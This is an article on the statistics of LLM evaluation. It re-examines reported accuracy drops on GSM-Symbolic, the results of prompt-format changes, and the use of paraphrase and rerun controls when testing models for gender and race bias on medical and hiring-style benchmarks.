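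GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and judged only 117 of the 945 to be irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a clause saying that a basketball player's three-point shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers". On those 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. If about 5% of answers changed in correctness, the 95% interval would extend roughly 4 points either way, which rules out a 30-point drop on these questions. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so progress in models can't fully explain the smaller drops.

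This doesn't show that ambiguity caused the original drop. The new clauses differ from those Mirzadeh and colleagues used, and the filter may have kept only the clauses that were easiest to ignore. A second model doing the same check kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two models agreed only modestly, although the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. The published kiwi problem is also hard to call ambiguous, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. Without the original problems, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from mistakes like subtracting the small kiwis and how much came from clauses that a careful person might also have included in the calculation.

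### Prompting techniques that may not raise accuracy

Small samples and selective results also affect claims that a particular style of prompt improves a model's answers. Długosz and colleagues cite a 2024 retest in which Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff compared several advanced prompting techniques with their baselines and generally found no statistically significant differences. Vaugrante and colleagues suggested that the field might be approaching a replication crisis like the one in psychology.

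A result like this counts more strongly against a technique when the originally claimed gain was larger. A retest on 200 questions that finds a gain of 1 point would typically contradict a claim that the technique adds 10 points, but not a claim that it adds 3.

In Długosz and colleagues' data, an average can hide the effect of a prompt. They gave the eight models with significant drops four new versions of the prompt, all with the same eight worked examples. One removed the phrase "Let's think step by step" and reworded the solutions. Another split each solution into sections headed "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a Python function, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on the GSM-Symbolic variants with the original prompt and three of the new ones.

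| Model | Original prompt | Reworded solutions | Solutions with headings | Python function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 39.7% | 37.0% | 46.0% | 66.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 27.5% | 25.7% | 29.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 22.8% | 24.6% | 28.3% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 61.1% | 61.5% | 71.2% | 65.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.4% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.4% | 16.6% | 13.2% | 55.1% |
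| Gemma-2b | 12.0% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Mathstral-7B | 75.1% | 68.7% | 77.7% | 78.9% |

Adding headings raised Gemma-2-9b's accuracy by 10 points and lowered Llama-3-8B's by 34. The seven models other than Llama gained 3.6 points on average, but Llama's drop brought the average across all eight to a loss of about 1 point. Gains of 2 or 3 points could be chance, because the 5,000 variants come from only 100 templates, but the changes for Gemma and Llama are too large for that.

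Llama-3-8B's drop in accuracy on the new prompts was larger than almost any of those that started the dispute over *GSM-Symbolic*, and many of its responses were blank. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time. The accuracy figures don't show whether this happened or the model simply stopped writing too early.

The new prompts also seemed to remove the gap between originals and variants. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the new prompts. Długosz and colleagues take this partly as a sign that the models had relied on familiar wording, though they say they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to format.

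Some of the change probably comes from selection. The new prompts were tried only on models whose drops had been significant, and a drop is more likely to be significant when chance has exaggerated it. The average drop in these eight models was 9.2 points with the original prompt, 4.0 with the reworded solutions and 3.2 with the headings. The average over all 20 models had been 5.3, so a fall to about that level would be unsurprising even if the new wording made no difference. The Python prompts are better evidence, because with them the average gap almost disappeared and large numbers no longer predicted mistakes. Phi-2, which had lost 20.3 points, did slightly better on the variants than on the originals when it wrote a Python function.

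### Paraphrase as a control condition

Many studies change one detail in a prompt to see whether it affects a model's answers, such as swapping a patient's gender and counting how often the diagnosis changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues point out that every such edit also changes the wording. If any edit changes the model's answers, a change after the gender swap isn't evidence that gender affected the diagnosis.

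Their solution is to also paraphrase the prompt without changing the detail being tested, and to compare the paraphrase's flip rate with the edit's. The paraphrase serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. It has to change about as much text as the edit, because larger rewordings cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%.

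They first tried this on 919 medical exam questions from MedQA, after removing cases where gender was clinically relevant. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and the p-value implies that swapping gender added at most about 3 points to the flip rate. Without the paraphrase comparison, someone might have reported the 14.9% as a serious gender bias.

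The 70-billion-parameter version gave a different result. Its flip rates were 7.4% for gender and 6.0% for paraphrases, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The paper's abstract mentions only the smaller model.

Run-to-run noise should affect both rates about equally, so the comparison is fair. But the 14.1% alone doesn't measure sensitivity to wording, because Yang and colleagues don't report how often the answers changed when they reran an unchanged MedQA prompt. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long workings before it answers, so the rate of change between identical runs could be substantial.

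A real, general sensitivity to wording can thus undermine a narrower claim, such as one of gender bias. If a model changes its diagnosis after harmless edits, a doctor has good reason to distrust it. But training the model to treat men and women alike wouldn't fix the problem, which is that its answers are arbitrary.

### MedPerturb against two controls

Gourabathina and colleagues created MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark of medical decisions, and reported that changes in gender and writing style influenced language models more than they did human experts. Yang and colleagues retested this on 100 cases with two Llama 3.1 models. Their edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of doubt or added colourful language. The models answered three yes/no questions, such as whether the patient could manage the problem at home.

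They compared 24 combinations of edit, question and model against the paraphrase control, using five statistical measures for each. Only five of the 120 tests were significant, all involving colourful language and the smaller model. This count makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is, because the measures overlap, and an effect appeared in two of the 24 combinations. With 100 cases and a flip rate of about 10% after both the edit and the paraphrase, the edit would have to cause flips about 12 percentage points more often than the paraphrase to pass their strict threshold. Their more sensitive measures, based on answer probabilities, also found no effect of gender.

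In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compared the same edits with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. They collected ten answers to each version at a temperature of 0.7, then pooled and shuffled the 20 answers for each case to see how large a difference chance would produce. By this standard, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a real effect. Doubtful and colourful language affected the answers to every question in both models, and swapping gender affected the answers to two questions in the larger model.

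Twelve of those 14 effects were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. So a rerun control can show that an edit changed the model's answers without showing which aspect of the edit was responsible. Yang and colleagues caution that the two tests used different statistics and that the paraphrase test is more demanding, so some of the 12 may have failed for those reasons. They also didn't test the paraphrases against reruns, which would have shown directly how much a harmless rewording changes the answers.

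The rerun test detects a shift of a given size more easily when a model's answers vary less from run to run, which affects comparisons between models. Swapping gender changed the two models' answers to the question about managing at home by almost the same amount, but the change was significant only for the larger model, whose answers varied less.

The paraphrase control works much better for gender than for style. Swapping a patient's gender might change a single word, and a paraphrase can match it by replacing "somewhat" with "fairly". Adding colourful language typically changed more than half of the text. To match one such edit, GPT-5.2 turned a short message about arm pain after sneezing into a long paragraph that called the pain "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and asked whether it was urgent, neither of which was in the patient's message. Added medical details may change the answers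 for good reasons, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this would make real effects harder to detect. The results for doubtful language are therefore weak evidence that it has no special effect.

### Effects that point in one direction

A claim of bias is usually about change in one direction, which a flip rate can't measure. Yang and colleagues tested for this with Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, by asking two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. When they changed a man's biography to a woman's, the log-odds of "professor" fell by about 0.5, and changing a woman's to a man's had the opposite effect. The result was highly statistically significant in both models and replicated on a separate set of 1,724 biographies.

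In the larger model, swapping gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Most biographies made the answer so obvious that a shift of 0.5 couldn't change it. The bias is well established, but it rarely changed the answer on this task. It might matter more with biographies that make the answer less obvious.

The evidence is less clear for Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases that tests for bias in pain treatment. The original 2021 study found that GPT-2 Large was more likely to deny treatment to some groups, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues compared eight groups in pairs and found significant differences in five of the 28 pairs. In three of the five, Asian men were again denied treatment more often. A paraphrase also had a significant effect in four of the five.

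That doesn't show the two effects were the same size, because two results can both be significant and still differ. A separate analysis tested the difference between Asian and White men directly and found no significant effect of race beyond that of a paraphrase. The two Qwen3 models also showed no such effect. The original claim is in doubt for GPT-2, but general sensitivity to wording doesn't obviously explain why Asian men repeatedly appeared at the bottom.

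Whether a test counts all changes or measures their direction matters most for DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark of decisions about people. In each of its 70 scenarios, Yang and colleagues compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 other profiles. Describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a favourable "yes" by an average of 1.0 in the larger Llama model. None of the 14 differences was significant against the paraphrase control.

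But these tests compared how far the answers moved, regardless of direction. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest, while a change of race raises them by 1 in every scenario. Both edits move the answers equally far, so the tests would find no difference, although only the change of race consistently favours a group. Paraphrases may not cancel out like this in practice, since in Q-Pain they also shifted the average. Yang and colleagues could settle this by reporting the average signed shift for the DiscrimEval paraphrases.
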